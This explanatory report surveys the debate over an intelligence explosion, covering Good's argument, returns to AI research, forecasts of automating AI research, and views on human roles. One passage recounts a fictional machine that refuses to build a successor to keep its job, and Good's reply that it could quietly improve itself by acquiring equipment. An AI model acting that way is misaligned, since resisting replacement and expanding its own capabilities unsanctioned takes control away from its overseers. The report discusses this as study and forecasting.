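# Intelligence explosion: when, or whether, it will occur, and what limits its timing

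## What an intelligence explosion is, and what it would mean for one to be near

An intelligence explosion is a sharp acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI), in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems and years of progress happen in months or less. The argument is that AI research is intellectual work, so AI systems that become good at intellectual work can build better successors, which can then do the same. Economists, philosophers and AI engineers disagree about whether this loop would speed up or slow down, and about how soon the answer will be known.

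The name comes from the British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture for IBM, Good (1959) imagined a "good enough" machine, costing perhaps $100 million, whose owners would use it to design a better one. He said an "explosion" would clearly occur at that point. He also guessed that a mechanical brain would not be much use until it was close to a critical size, so the world would go quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many exceedingly good ones.

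### Good's argument and its missing premise

Most later writers quote a version from six years afterwards. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. With its steps numbered, his argument runs:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine (he thought this more likely than not before the year 2000).
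2. Such a machine far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
3. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
4. So the machine can design better machines than people can.
5. Conclusion: there will "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and machines will leave human intelligence far behind.

The conclusion depends on repetition, as the philosopher David Chalmers explained in *The Singularity* (2010). He argues that an ultraintelligent machine can design something better than the best machine people can design. People designed the ultraintelligent machine, so it can design something better than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor, and the result is a sequence of ever more intelligent machines.

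An endless sequence of improvements does not necessarily produce an explosion. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10 per cent better, which designs one that is 5 per cent better, then 2.5 per cent, with each gain half the size of the last. Every machine surpasses its maker, as the argument requires, but none is ever more than about 21 per cent better than the first. Good's conclusion also requires that each improvement make the next at least as easy, a premise he did not state. If every machine can design one that is 10 per cent better, the tenth generation is 2.6 times as good as the first machine and the fiftieth is 117 times as good.

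This premise is now called the proportionality thesis. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) quotes Chalmers's version, in which a given increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems that the improved systems can design. Much of the later dispute is about whether this is true. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) objects to the word "unquestionably" because an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find, or if the loop has to wait for something that AI cannot supply.

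Good came closest to defending the premise in a reply to B. V. Bowden, who had argued on British television that building a machine only as clever as a person would be pointless, because it is easier to produce human brains by having children. Good answered that if such a machine could be built, one costing twice as much could probably be ultraintelligent. He gave no grounds for this estimate, which covers only the step from human level to far above it, not the cost of any later steps.

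Good was more careful about whether the machines would cooperate. In one science fiction story, a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. Good replied that such a machine could still improve itself little by little, by acquiring new equipment, until nobody would recognise it. Chalmers handles the problem more generally. His conclusion holds only if there are no "defeaters", meaning anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest, or a deliberate decision to prevent it. So a person can accept the whole argument and still expect no explosion, because they think governments or companies will choose to stop one.

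### The feedback loop and its three outcomes

In current AI research, the loop runs through algorithms. Better algorithms get more capability out of the same chips, and more capable AI systems contribute more to the research that produces better algorithms. But researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, so each further advance takes more work than the one before. The outcome depends on which effect is larger.

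Cunningham and colleagues combine them in one number, an elasticity. It is the percentage change in the pace of new improvements when algorithmic efficiency rises by one per cent and the number of human researchers and the stock of chips stay fixed. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computing power a given level of capability requires. If the elasticity is below one, efficiency keeps rising but its growth rate falls. If it is exactly one, growth is exponential, and every doubling takes as long as the last. If it is above one, each doubling takes less time than the last.

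The figures below are invented to show the difference. In each row, the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. Each later doubling takes 1.5 times as long as the one before it, the same time, or half the time, depending on the row.

| Outcome | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Time to reach 16 times the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fizzles | 12 months | 18 | 27 | 40.5 | about 8 years |
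| Stays exponential | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | 4 years |
| Accelerates | 12 months | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | under 2 years |

All three rows have the same first doubling, so observing the total for a year would not be enough to tell them apart. Progress continues even when an explosion fizzles. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth is quadratic when the elasticity is one half, so the total eventually becomes large, though it falls further and further behind an exponential.

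Yudkowsky, who wrote about the same three outcomes under the names "fizzle", "combustion" and "explosion", describes a harsher fizzle, in which the return on cognitive work grows only with its logarithm. Using natural logarithms, 1,000 units of work produce 6.908 units of improvement. Reinvesting that improvement produces 6.915 units in the next round and 6.915 again in the round after, so the process has in effect finished. Combustion resembles the history of the world economy, where billions of people reinvest what they discover and growth stays roughly exponential. AI raises the growth rate gradually as it takes over more of the work. In an explosion, an AI system rewrites its own software or acquires far more hardware, and so gains from each improvement quickly enough to use those gains in the next.

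Yudkowsky introduces these cases with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942. Enrico Fermi's team raised the average number of further neutrons produced by each neutron to 1.0006, and the reaction's intensity doubled every two minutes until they shut it down. It doubled this slowly because a small fraction of the neutrons were delayed. If the prompt neutrons alone had reached 1.0006, the intensity would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi could work safely within that narrow margin because he understood uranium; he could not have learned of the danger from a graph of past readings. Yudkowsky notes that uranium is not intelligent and says he is not arguing by analogy. Still, the example illustrates a difficulty, because nobody has a comparable theory of how hard it is to improve an AI system, and forecasters have to rely mostly on graphs of past progress.

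### Four claims that people run together

The weakest claim is that AI contributes to AI research. This report follows Ord in calling any such contribution recursive self-improvement, whether people still do almost all the research or AI does all of it, and whether or not progress speeds up as a result. In this sense the process began years ago, since researchers were using AI to find better ways of training neural networks as early as 2016. Whitfill and Cunningham, two researchers at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, note that Elon Musk and Andrej Karpathy have used the phrase for any feedback from AI to its own improvement, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to produce faster-than-exponential growth, or for AI that improves with no human involvement. An announcement that recursive self-improvement has started can therefore be trivial or momentous,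 depending on which of these the speaker means.

A stronger claim is that AI could do all of the research. Cunningham and colleagues count AI research as automatable once AI can, on its own, make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers, at the same cost. This definition concerns only what AI is able to do, and companies might still employ people because regulations require it or because organisations are slow to change.

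Neither claim settles whether progress would then sustain its own acceleration (the bottom row of the table), which means that it keeps speeding up with no growth in human researchers or computing power. Full automation does not guarantee this, since a laboratory staffed entirely by AI systems can run into diminishing returns just as a human one can. Nor is full automation required in principle, because the definition only holds the human contribution constant. In their paper, Cunningham and colleagues judge, from a rough calculation, that the loop is currently too weak to sustain an acceleration but is getting stronger. Whitfill and Cunningham add that they cannot rule out an extended, rapid acceleration.

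The most extreme claim is that capability grows towards infinity by some definite date. The accelerating row of the table would do this if it continued forever, because each doubling takes half as long as the last (12, 6, 3, then 1.5 months), so infinitely many doublings would fit within 24 months. Cunningham and colleagues use the term "intelligence explosion" only for this case. Most other writers use it more broadly. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) wrote of human-level AI leading "fairly rapidly" to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. Chalmers (2012), in *The singularity*, described a rapid increase to far above human level, as each generation of systems creates a more intelligent one. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes capability would literally become infinite. A model in which it does may still describe part of the growth well before failing, as models of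 exponential population growth do when food runs out.

Here the term has the broader meaning given at the start, an acceleration in which AI-driven research compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Because this definition concerns speed, an explosion and self-sustaining acceleration can each occur without the other. If automation suddenly made research ten times as fast and diminishing returns then set in, two years of progress would still arrive in under three months before the pace dropped. That would be a brief explosion that did not sustain itself. If instead each doubling took only 5 per cent less time than the last, starting from a year, progress would sustain its own acceleration, but after ten doublings the next would still take about seven months.

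A software intelligence explosion, now central to the debate, is one driven by better algorithms alone, on a fixed stock of chips. It matters because it would not have to wait for new chip factories. In the usual model, doubling algorithmic efficiency lets the same chips do the work of twice as many AI researchers, and this larger workforce looks for the next doubling. Ord says this is really an explosion of efficiency, or of labour, since the model adds workers without making any of them cleverer. He regards it as something like a lower bound, because AI systems could also use their research to become more intelligent.

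### What "near" would mean

"When, or whether, will it happen?" contains three questions, and an answer to one is not an answer to the others.

The first is when AI systems will be able to do AI research without people. Many forecasts address only this, and readers easily mistake them for forecasts of an explosion.

Whether acceleration follows automation depends on the proportionality thesis, or in economists' terms, on whether the elasticity is above one once AI does the research. The date of automation doesn't bear on this directly, since a person could be certain that AI will automate the work by 2030 and just as certain that progress will then fizzle.

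The last question is how fast and how far an acceleration would go. Chalmers was deliberately cautious about speed. In his version, human-level AI arrives "before long", meaning within centuries, and each step beyond it comes "soon after", meaning within decades. His argument could be entirely right even if a year's worth of progress never happened in a month. It is also unclear how far an acceleration would go. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at improving some parts of AI development than others, which could produce growth spurts that stall when the neglected parts become bottlenecks or the improved parts reach a ceiling. For example, software that already runs at half its maximum possible efficiency can at most double in speed. They also allow for an acceleration confined to narrow abilities, such as optimising algorithms, that leaves most of the economy largely unchanged.

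For an explosion to be near, automation has to be close, the returns have to be high enough to bring a large speed-up, and the speed-up has to last long enough to produce years of progress in months. There are three broad camps. One holds that all of this is likely within a few years. Another expects people and AI systems to do research together for decades, with AI speeding up the work and people remaining necessary. The third holds that an explosion will not happen, however good AI systems become at research.

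## The view that an explosion is a few years away

People who expect an explosion soon point out that engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already hand much of their coding and some of their experiments to AI systems, and that the leading companies aim to automate more. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest recent statement of the case. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jack Clark. They wrote in a personal capacity, as Stan (2026) reported in *The window for action may close*.

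They expect AI to automate most, and possibly all, AI research within a few years. They are less sure that this would trigger an explosion, saying only that it could and that the possibility deserves urgent preparation.

### From longer tasks to automated research

AI already does part of the work of building AI. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), the company's AI system, Claude, writes over 80 per cent of its new code. But people disagree about what such figures mean. *When AI Builds AI* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes some observers who see the start of Good's feedback loop and others who see ordinary tools, much like the spreadsheets that replaced paper.

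Chan and colleagues accept that older technologies also had feedback loops. Better computer chips, for example, run the software that engineers use to design new chips. They think AI may differ by taking over more of the work. An engineer with a faster computer still has to design the chip, but if AI systems replace people in one research task after another, each software advance speeds up a larger share of the research needed for the next.

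AI systems are also completing longer tasks. Researchers measure this with the time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. Anthropic says that its best model in March 2024 could complete four-minute software tasks, and that its best model two years later could complete 12-hour ones. Chan and colleagues project from the recent trend that by mid-2028 AI systems will be able to complete research projects lasting several months, though they call such extrapolations tentative.

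A rough calculation shows that the projected horizon depends heavily on the doubling time. Starting from 12 hours in March 2026, a doubling every four months (Anthropic's figure) gives about 1,300 hours by mid-2028, or seven months of full-time work. The three-month doubling that Chan and colleagues cite gives about three years of work, and the older trend of a doubling every seven months gives one month. All three results are far beyond any measured horizon. METR put the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at "at least" 16 hours, and said this was near the limit of what its tasks could measure.

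Chan and colleagues think AI could automate AI research before most other work, because the research happens almost entirely on computers and many of its results are easy to score. AI companies also know their own work better than anyone else's and would gain a large advantage over competitors by automating it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a similar point in 2024 in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. Critics often object that AI will struggle with many jobs, such as those that need robots. Aschenbrenner replied that AI has to automate only AI research, because the resulting systems could then solve the rest.

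### How many AI researchers one company could run

A company that has trained one expert-level AI researcher can run as many copies as its chips allow. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (2025) offers a way to estimate the number. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, calculated it roughly as follows:

1. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip, for running its models, as opposed to training them.
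2. Allowing for the low utilisation typical of this work, these chips could perform about 10²⁵ operations a day.
3. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, probably needed 100 to 600 billion operations to produce one token, a piece of text averaging about three-quarters of a word. Dividing gives 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI combined this with an estimate from usage figures and settled on about 19 trillion.
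4. Dividing the daily tokens by the number needed for one person's day of work gives the number of workers.

The last step is the hardest, because nobody knows how many tokens equal a day of human work. Epoch AI estimated this in two ways, from the speed of human thought and from the number of tokens GPT-5 used on software tasks that take people an hour. Chan and colleagues used the same method but counted the tokens that models produced in up to eight hours on a test of AI research skills.

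| Basis for a day's work | Tokens per worker per day | Tokens available per day | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of human thought (Epoch AI) | 240,000 | 19 trillion | about 80 million |
| Hour-long software tasks (Epoch AI) | 800,000 to 8 million | 19 trillion | 2.4 to 24 million |
| Test of AI research skills (Chan and colleagues) | 500,000 | 10 trillion | 20 million |

Epoch AI's combined estimate was 7 million workers, with a 90 per cent range from 400,000 to about 300 million. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction, so their estimate of 20 million could be as low as 2 million or as high as 200 million. An older method, which divides a company's computing power by an estimate of the human brain's, gives only about 100,000. Even that is ten times the combined staff of the frontier AI companies, which Epoch AI puts at around 10,000 people, many of them not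 researchers. AI could therefore greatly enlarge the research workforce even if the larger estimates are much too high.

These workers may be worth less than their number suggests. Epoch AI says that OpenAI could not do the jobs of 7 million people, because the count covers only tasks that AI can already perform. To turn it into a count of researchers, Chan and colleagues assume that an expert-level system would need about as much computing power as today's systems. If the first one needed 100 times as much for a day's work, their estimate of 20 million researchers would fall to 200,000. The company would also have to take the chips away from its paying customers. Chan and colleagues also concede that even an enormous number of mediocre researchers might be no substitute for one genius.

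Coordination is a separate problem. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, compares research with manufacturing. Doubling a factory's inputs at least doubles its output, because a second factory can repeat the work of the first, whereas a second research team that does so only produces the same idea again, which is nearly worthless. Millions of AI researchers would have to divide a problem into parts, work on them separately and combine the results, and some problems have to be solved in sequence.

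The 7 million workers would also have to share chips. According to Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI had about 620,000 chips left for training and experiments, or about one for every eleven workers.

Chan and colleagues defend the idea that the number of researchers matters by asking what would happen if companies had a tenth as many, or if the ones they have worked at a tenth of the speed. They think progress would slow dramatically. This is plausible, but it is better evidence that companies need their current researchers than that they could use a thousand times more, since the additional ones might spend their time repeating each other's work or waiting for chips.

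### How the workforce could grow without new chips

The copying step makes the workforce jump in size once. For an explosion, the larger workforce must then build better AI systems that enlarge it again.

Holders of this view expect these improvements to come mainly from software, which includes training data and research methods as well as algorithms. A company can use a better AI system for research almost as soon as the system exists, without waiting for new chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion* (2025) makes the same argument assuming a fixed stock of chips, and adds that better algorithms have historically also reduced the computing power needed for experiments and training runs.

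Chan and colleagues say that after full automation, even the current pace of efficiency improvements would make the AI workforce 100 times as large within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. They base their estimate on the price of running a language model at a given level of performance, which has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. A 100-fold gain takes about two years at the slowest of these rates and eight months at the fastest. Better chips account for some of the fall in price, so software improvements alone would take longer.

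That calculation holds the pace of improvement constant. The paper then considers a growing workforce that speeds it up. How much it does so depends on the returns to research (r), the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. If r is above one, each doubling comes sooner than the last. From published estimates of r, which average above one, the paper calculates that each doubling of software quality would take about 76 per cent as long as the one before. The first would take four and a half months, as it does now, and nine would take about 17 months. Progress would by then be more than ten times as fast as today, and what now takes a year would take about five weeks.

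This calculation counts time from full automation. It starts at today's pace of progress and leaves out any sudden jump when millions of AI researchers start work, which makes it cautious. But it also leaves out shortages of chips and data, which could slow progress.

### Where its holders disagree

The best-known holders of this view are not independent of one another. Clark co-wrote both the September paper and Anthropic's account, and the two people who wrote the Forethought report also worked on the September paper. Several work for companies that stand to gain if people believe their systems are about to become far more powerful, although they are also asking governments to supervise those companies more closely. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it first seems, and their differences are more informative.

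One difference is over how much originality AI needs. In his May 2026 essay *Automating AI Research*, Clark gave better-than-even odds that AI could build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. He doesn't think AI can yet invent radical new ideas, but he doesn't think it has to, because researchers mostly make progress by scaling up a system that works, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Ideas as big as the transformer, the design behind current language models, are rare.

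Clark's evidence is stronger for engineering than for research. In one test, AI systems had to train small language models to perform better, a small-scale version of building a successor. The best scored 25 to 28 per cent, against 51 per cent for versions trained by human experts. In another project, mathematicians used an AI system on about 700 open problems and got 13 solutions, one of which they considered interesting. Clark concludes that AI can automate much, perhaps all, of AI engineering, but that whether it can automate research is still an open question. His forecast is also about automation, and he expects an uncreative AI system to keep improving itself, but more slowly than one with new ideas.

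In Anthropic's account, Clark and Marina Favaro are more cautious about the role of people. They describe three futures: progress stalls, AI does most of the work while people choose its direction, or AI builds its own successors. They think the evidence points to the second. They still expect progress to compound in that case, because each person would direct far more work. But they mention Amdahl's law, a principle from computing that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole. Anthropic already has this problem, because its engineers now struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it.

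Whether the third future follows depends largely on research judgement, such as knowing which problems matter and when to abandon an approach. Anthropic tested this on 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the suggestion was better than the researcher's. The best model's suggestion was judged better 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. On another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20 per cent of the time. The models have improved on this measure, but the test mostly shows that AI can improve on people's mistakes, and its results depend on an AI judge.

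Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI has reached its target of an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but setting a target is weak evidence that a company will meet it. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also admits it does not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement, by which it means something much stronger than AI contributing to AI research.

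Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, goes further than Clark and says that the acceleration has begun. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is helping to build its successors. Chan and colleagues, writing in the same month, judged that the productivity gains had not reached the level needed for an explosion, though newer systems were probably getting close. Both can be right, because AI can speed up progress without speeding it up enough to sustain the acceleration. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, so he evidently thinks it is close enough to need a law but not inevitable.

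The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has described the process in the most detail. In its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, AI first automates coding and then research. By the autumn of 2027, about 300,000 copies of a superhuman AI researcher are at work, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person. That is equivalent to the labour of 15 million people, close to the estimates in the table. But the AI researchers do not have enough chips for their experiments, so algorithmic progress becomes only about 50 times as fast, which is still a year of progress in about a week. The group has since revised its dates, but its reasoning shows that even people who expect very fast change think progress would speed up by much less than the workforce grows.

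### What the September paper concedes

Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed. They identify four frictions: diminishing returns, limits on computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that take a fixed amount of time. Their estimates of diminishing returns have wide margins of error, and they consider the evidence on computing power mixed. They know of no data on which research tasks will be hard to automate, and no direct evidence on how much training runs, which can take three months or more, would slow progress.

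Data could also run short. The supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028, and people may struggle to produce useful examples for systems that outperform them. In mathematics and coding, AI systems already learn from their own attempts, because a computer can quickly check whether an answer is correct. This partly works in AI research too, because an AI system can change training code and measure the result. Results in biology often can't be checked so quickly, so an explosion in AI research might improve AI much less in other fields.

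Effects outside the laboratory may also lag because scientists would still have to run experiments, manufacturers would need specialised materials, and regulators would have rules to enforce. For these reasons, the authors say, even AI systems far better than people at everything might not speed up technology much. Anthropic's account gives the example of a drug, whose effects over decades of use no amount of intelligence can reveal early. An explosion as defined here could therefore happen inside a few companies while most people noticed little change for some time.

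### The premises

The view that an explosion is a few years away depends on the following premises:

1. AI systems will be able to do nearly all AI research within a few years, including most of the judgement that people now supply.
2. These systems will be cheap enough for a company to run very large numbers of them.
3. A much larger workforce will produce much faster progress, even though its members share a limited stock of chips and data.
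4. Discoveries will not become harder faster than AI becomes better at making them, at least until years of progress have happened in months.
5. Training runs and other slow steps will become shorter, or AI companies will find ways around them.
6. Companies and governments will not stop or greatly slow the process.

Someone who gave each premise an 80 per cent chance, assuming the ones before it were true, would give the whole list about a 26 per cent chance. This somewhat understates the chance of an explosion, because the list describes only one route to it. AI could also help to design and manufacture chips, which would make the third premise easier to satisfy, and progress could speed up a great deal while people still chose the direction of research, which would make the first premise less necessary.

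## The view that people and AI will work together for decades

People who hold this view agree that AI already helps to build better AI, and most expect it to help much more. They doubt that people will stop taking part in this work within a few years, or that runaway progress will follow if they do. Some think society adopts new technology slowly. Others think friction greatly weakens the feedback loop in which AI improves AI, or that intelligence grows in groups, which will continue to include both people and machines. Only the writers who stress slow adoption speak of decades. The rest expect people and AI to keep working together for a few years, or give no date.

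### Why people might keep working with better machines

Economists argue that employers could still have a reason to hire people even once AI is better than them at every part of research. Their argument rests on comparative advantage, the principle that workers should do the tasks for which they give up the least other work.

Suppose an AI system can design 10 experiments or check 4 results in an hour, while a person can design 1 experiment or check 2 results. The AI system is faster at both, but in the time it takes to check one result, it could design two and a half experiments. In the time a person takes to check one result, they could design only half an experiment. So people should do the checking. The table shows what a laboratory could complete with 100 hours of AI labour and 100 hours of human labour if every experiment needs one check.

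| Division of work | Experiments designed and checked |
|---|---|
| AI works alone | 286 |
| People design, AI does the rest | 314 |
| People check, AI does the rest | 429 |

With people checking, the laboratory completes half as many experiments again as AI would alone, even though AI checks results twice as fast.

Companies will employ people only if their work is worth at least what it costs. An hour of human checking saves half an hour of AI time, so a company would never pay more for it than half the price of an AI-hour. If an AI-hour costs $40, the person's hour is worth up to $20, but if it costs $1, the person's hour is worth at most 50 cents, which would not cover the cost of a desk. Human checking also adds little when AI labour is plentiful. With 100,000 AI-hours available, the 100 hours of human checking would raise output by only 0.05%. A chip shortage would hold AI researchers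 back, but it would also help to keep people employed by keeping AI labour expensive.

People can also slow the work down if each experiment depends on the result of the last. The table assumes instead that many experiments run side by side. An AI system working alone needs 6 minutes to design an experiment and 15 to check it, or 21 in all. If a person does the checking, the total rises to 36 minutes, or more when that person is not at work. A company in a hurry might then prefer to leave people out, even though including them would increase its total output.

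### Slow spread: AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known version of the view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which they regard as transformative. They distinguish four stages: invention of new AI methods, such as language models; innovation, which turns methods into products; adoption, a person's or firm's decision to use a product; and diffusion, the wider spread of its use. Each stage has its own limits on its speed, and they expect large economic effects to take decades.

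The main precedent cited for this view is electricity. Factories gained little from it for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because the gains came only when owners redesigned whole factories around the production line. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. Epic, a medical software company, built a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already found. Safety also slows learning. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to improve through a similar feedback loop, because developers could not risk crashes to teach them.

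Narayanan and Kapoor expect human work to shift towards controlling AI and specifying what it should do, much as factory workers moved from manual labour to supervising machines. They think employers will want people to control AI because badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be profitable. But they don't expect people to approve every action. They say that requiring this would lead people to approve actions without checking them, or let a less careful competitor win. They accept that a person teamed with an AI system in chess can hardly do better than defer to it, but they think few real tasks resemble chess in this way.

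They say less about AI research itself. They accept that recursive self-improvement might speed up the invention of methods without limit, but they think a gradual increase in automation is more likely. One reason is that AI researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas, which led them to neglect neural networks for decades. They also cite Johan Chu and James Evans's analysis of over a billion citations, which found that new ideas had more difficulty breaking through in fields that published more papers. If that applies to AI, a large increase in machine-written research might produce less progress than its volume suggests.

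The difficulty for this version is that an AI company invents the methods, builds the tools and is the first to use them, so it does not have to wait for hospitals or factories. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* adds that the experts needed to train AI in research already work at the company. Slow adoption outside the laboratories therefore need not slow research inside them. Narayanan and Kapoor would not regard this as a refutation, because they argue that benefits and risks come mainly from deployment and that the speed of invention is not directly relevant. Their argument is therefore mostly about what an intelligence explosion would change, and only secondarily about whether one will occur.

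The need for revenue could still slow AI laboratories. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that AI companies must eventually justify the cost of training through customers, whose use of AI also generates data for improving it. But investors have so far been willing to fund losses, so an intelligence explosion might happen before this limit takes effect.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, maintained that their framework would hold even if AI improved itself, because many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the AI systems. By July 2026, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan was defending the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. He still thought that nothing a company could achieve in a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of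 work.

In a note that September, Narayanan explained why he expects people to remain necessary inside the laboratories too. He argues that AI can take over anything people understand well enough to specify as a task, but that people keep what he calls the interstitial work, which connects the tasks and is hard to formalise. Even if AI automated every task, there would still be a human bottleneck. He cites software engineering, where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code but still need engineers and release software only moderately faster. This is a better answer than the history of electricity, but it depends on the prediction that some essential work will stay hard to specify. Narayanan says that a fully closed loop, with no human bottleneck, would upset the balance, and he suggests that governments regulate it.

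### Progress with friction

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, starts inside the laboratories. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he lists what runaway improvement would require:

1. The loop is closed, so that AI systems can keep producing improved successors.
2. The loop amplifies itself, so that each generation brings larger improvements than the last.
3. The loop keeps running without losing efficiency.

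Lambert thinks AI will become central to AI research, but that friction will make all of these assumptions fail. AI is good at improving a single score, but a leading model has to do many things well at once. He estimates that over 90 per cent of the difficulty of post-training, the later stage in which developers refine a model's abilities and behaviour, lies in the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance. Adding more AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, also brings diminishing returns, because they tend to propose similar solutions and somebody has to direct them. A researcher can usefully run three or four agents, and some can run 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 tasks a day. Company leaders must also decide which projects get the chips, though Lambert considers this a minor limit.

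He expects progress to look "more linear than exponential" in retrospect, and the era of lossy self-improvement to last a few years. He accepts that AI could replace most remote workers in that time. He is forecasting very fast change without an explosion, and his forecast barely covers the decades that follow.

Whether progress looks linear depends on the measure. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that each five-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, its combined score for AI models, corresponds to a doubling of the time horizon. If the index rises linearly, the length of task that AI can complete therefore grows exponentially. No one can properly test Lambert's forecast until he names a measure.

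In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the futurist and science fiction writer Ramez Naam estimates that the loop of AI improving AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger than it is now to sustain itself. He expects AI to do research autonomously at some point, but thinks that, because of diminishing returns, a runaway loop would need a major conceptual breakthrough. He also notes that OpenAI's models complete much shorter research tasks on their own than benchmarks would suggest.

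Naam does expect superhuman AI in narrow fields such as formal mathematics, but he thinks such skill will not automatically become good judgement elsewhere.

His estimate does not imply a wait of decades, because the timing depends less on how far the loop is from the threshold than on how fast it is strengthening. The loop would reach the threshold in about two to three and a half years if its strength doubled every year, and in 17 to 24 years if its strength grew by 10 per cent a year.

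In his October follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam examined whether very large numbers of agents could make up the difference. In the experiments he reviews, more agents often solve problems faster, but the gains on harder problems shrink quickly and may stop. This supports Lambert's point about duplication, though Naam says he has less experimental data than he would like, and the results concern today's models.

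The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel disputes the idea that AI research is too broad for machines to master. According to Noah Smith's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* in Noahpinion, Patel compares AI research to mathematics, in which AI went from failing at simple sums to solving famous problems within about three years. He argues that persistence and the ability to connect distant ideas help in both fields, and that AI can check its answers and practise in both. Once AI matches the best researchers, each automated researcher would do about 50 times as much work a week as a person, because it would work about ten times as fast and never stop. The natural answer to Patel is Lambert's distinction between improving one score and improving a whole model. Which of them is right depends on how much of a good model's quality a computer can score.

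Friction may also be too weak to prevent an explosion. Technologik's essay uses the example of a process that is 95 per cent automated to make the same point as Amdahl's law, that the part left unautomated limits the overall speed-up. But if the automated part took no time, the whole process would still run 20 times as fast, and a year of progress would take under three weeks. The slow part would have to make up more than a quarter of the original work to keep the speed-up below fourfold. Human bottlenecks of a few per cent would therefore not be enough on their own, and diminishing returns would also have to slow progress substantially.

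Naam had also argued that AI progress showed no sign of speeding up. Less than six weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) presented evidence that it had. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives their range as 1.3 to 3 times. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of it. They also saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, although they were not confident about this.

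The estimate is fragile. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models, and much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Outsiders can't check it fully, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, raises another explanation in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*. Companies have enormously expanded their use of chips to run the AI systems that write code and design experiments, so part of what METR attributes to AI may reflect how much Anthropic spends on running it.

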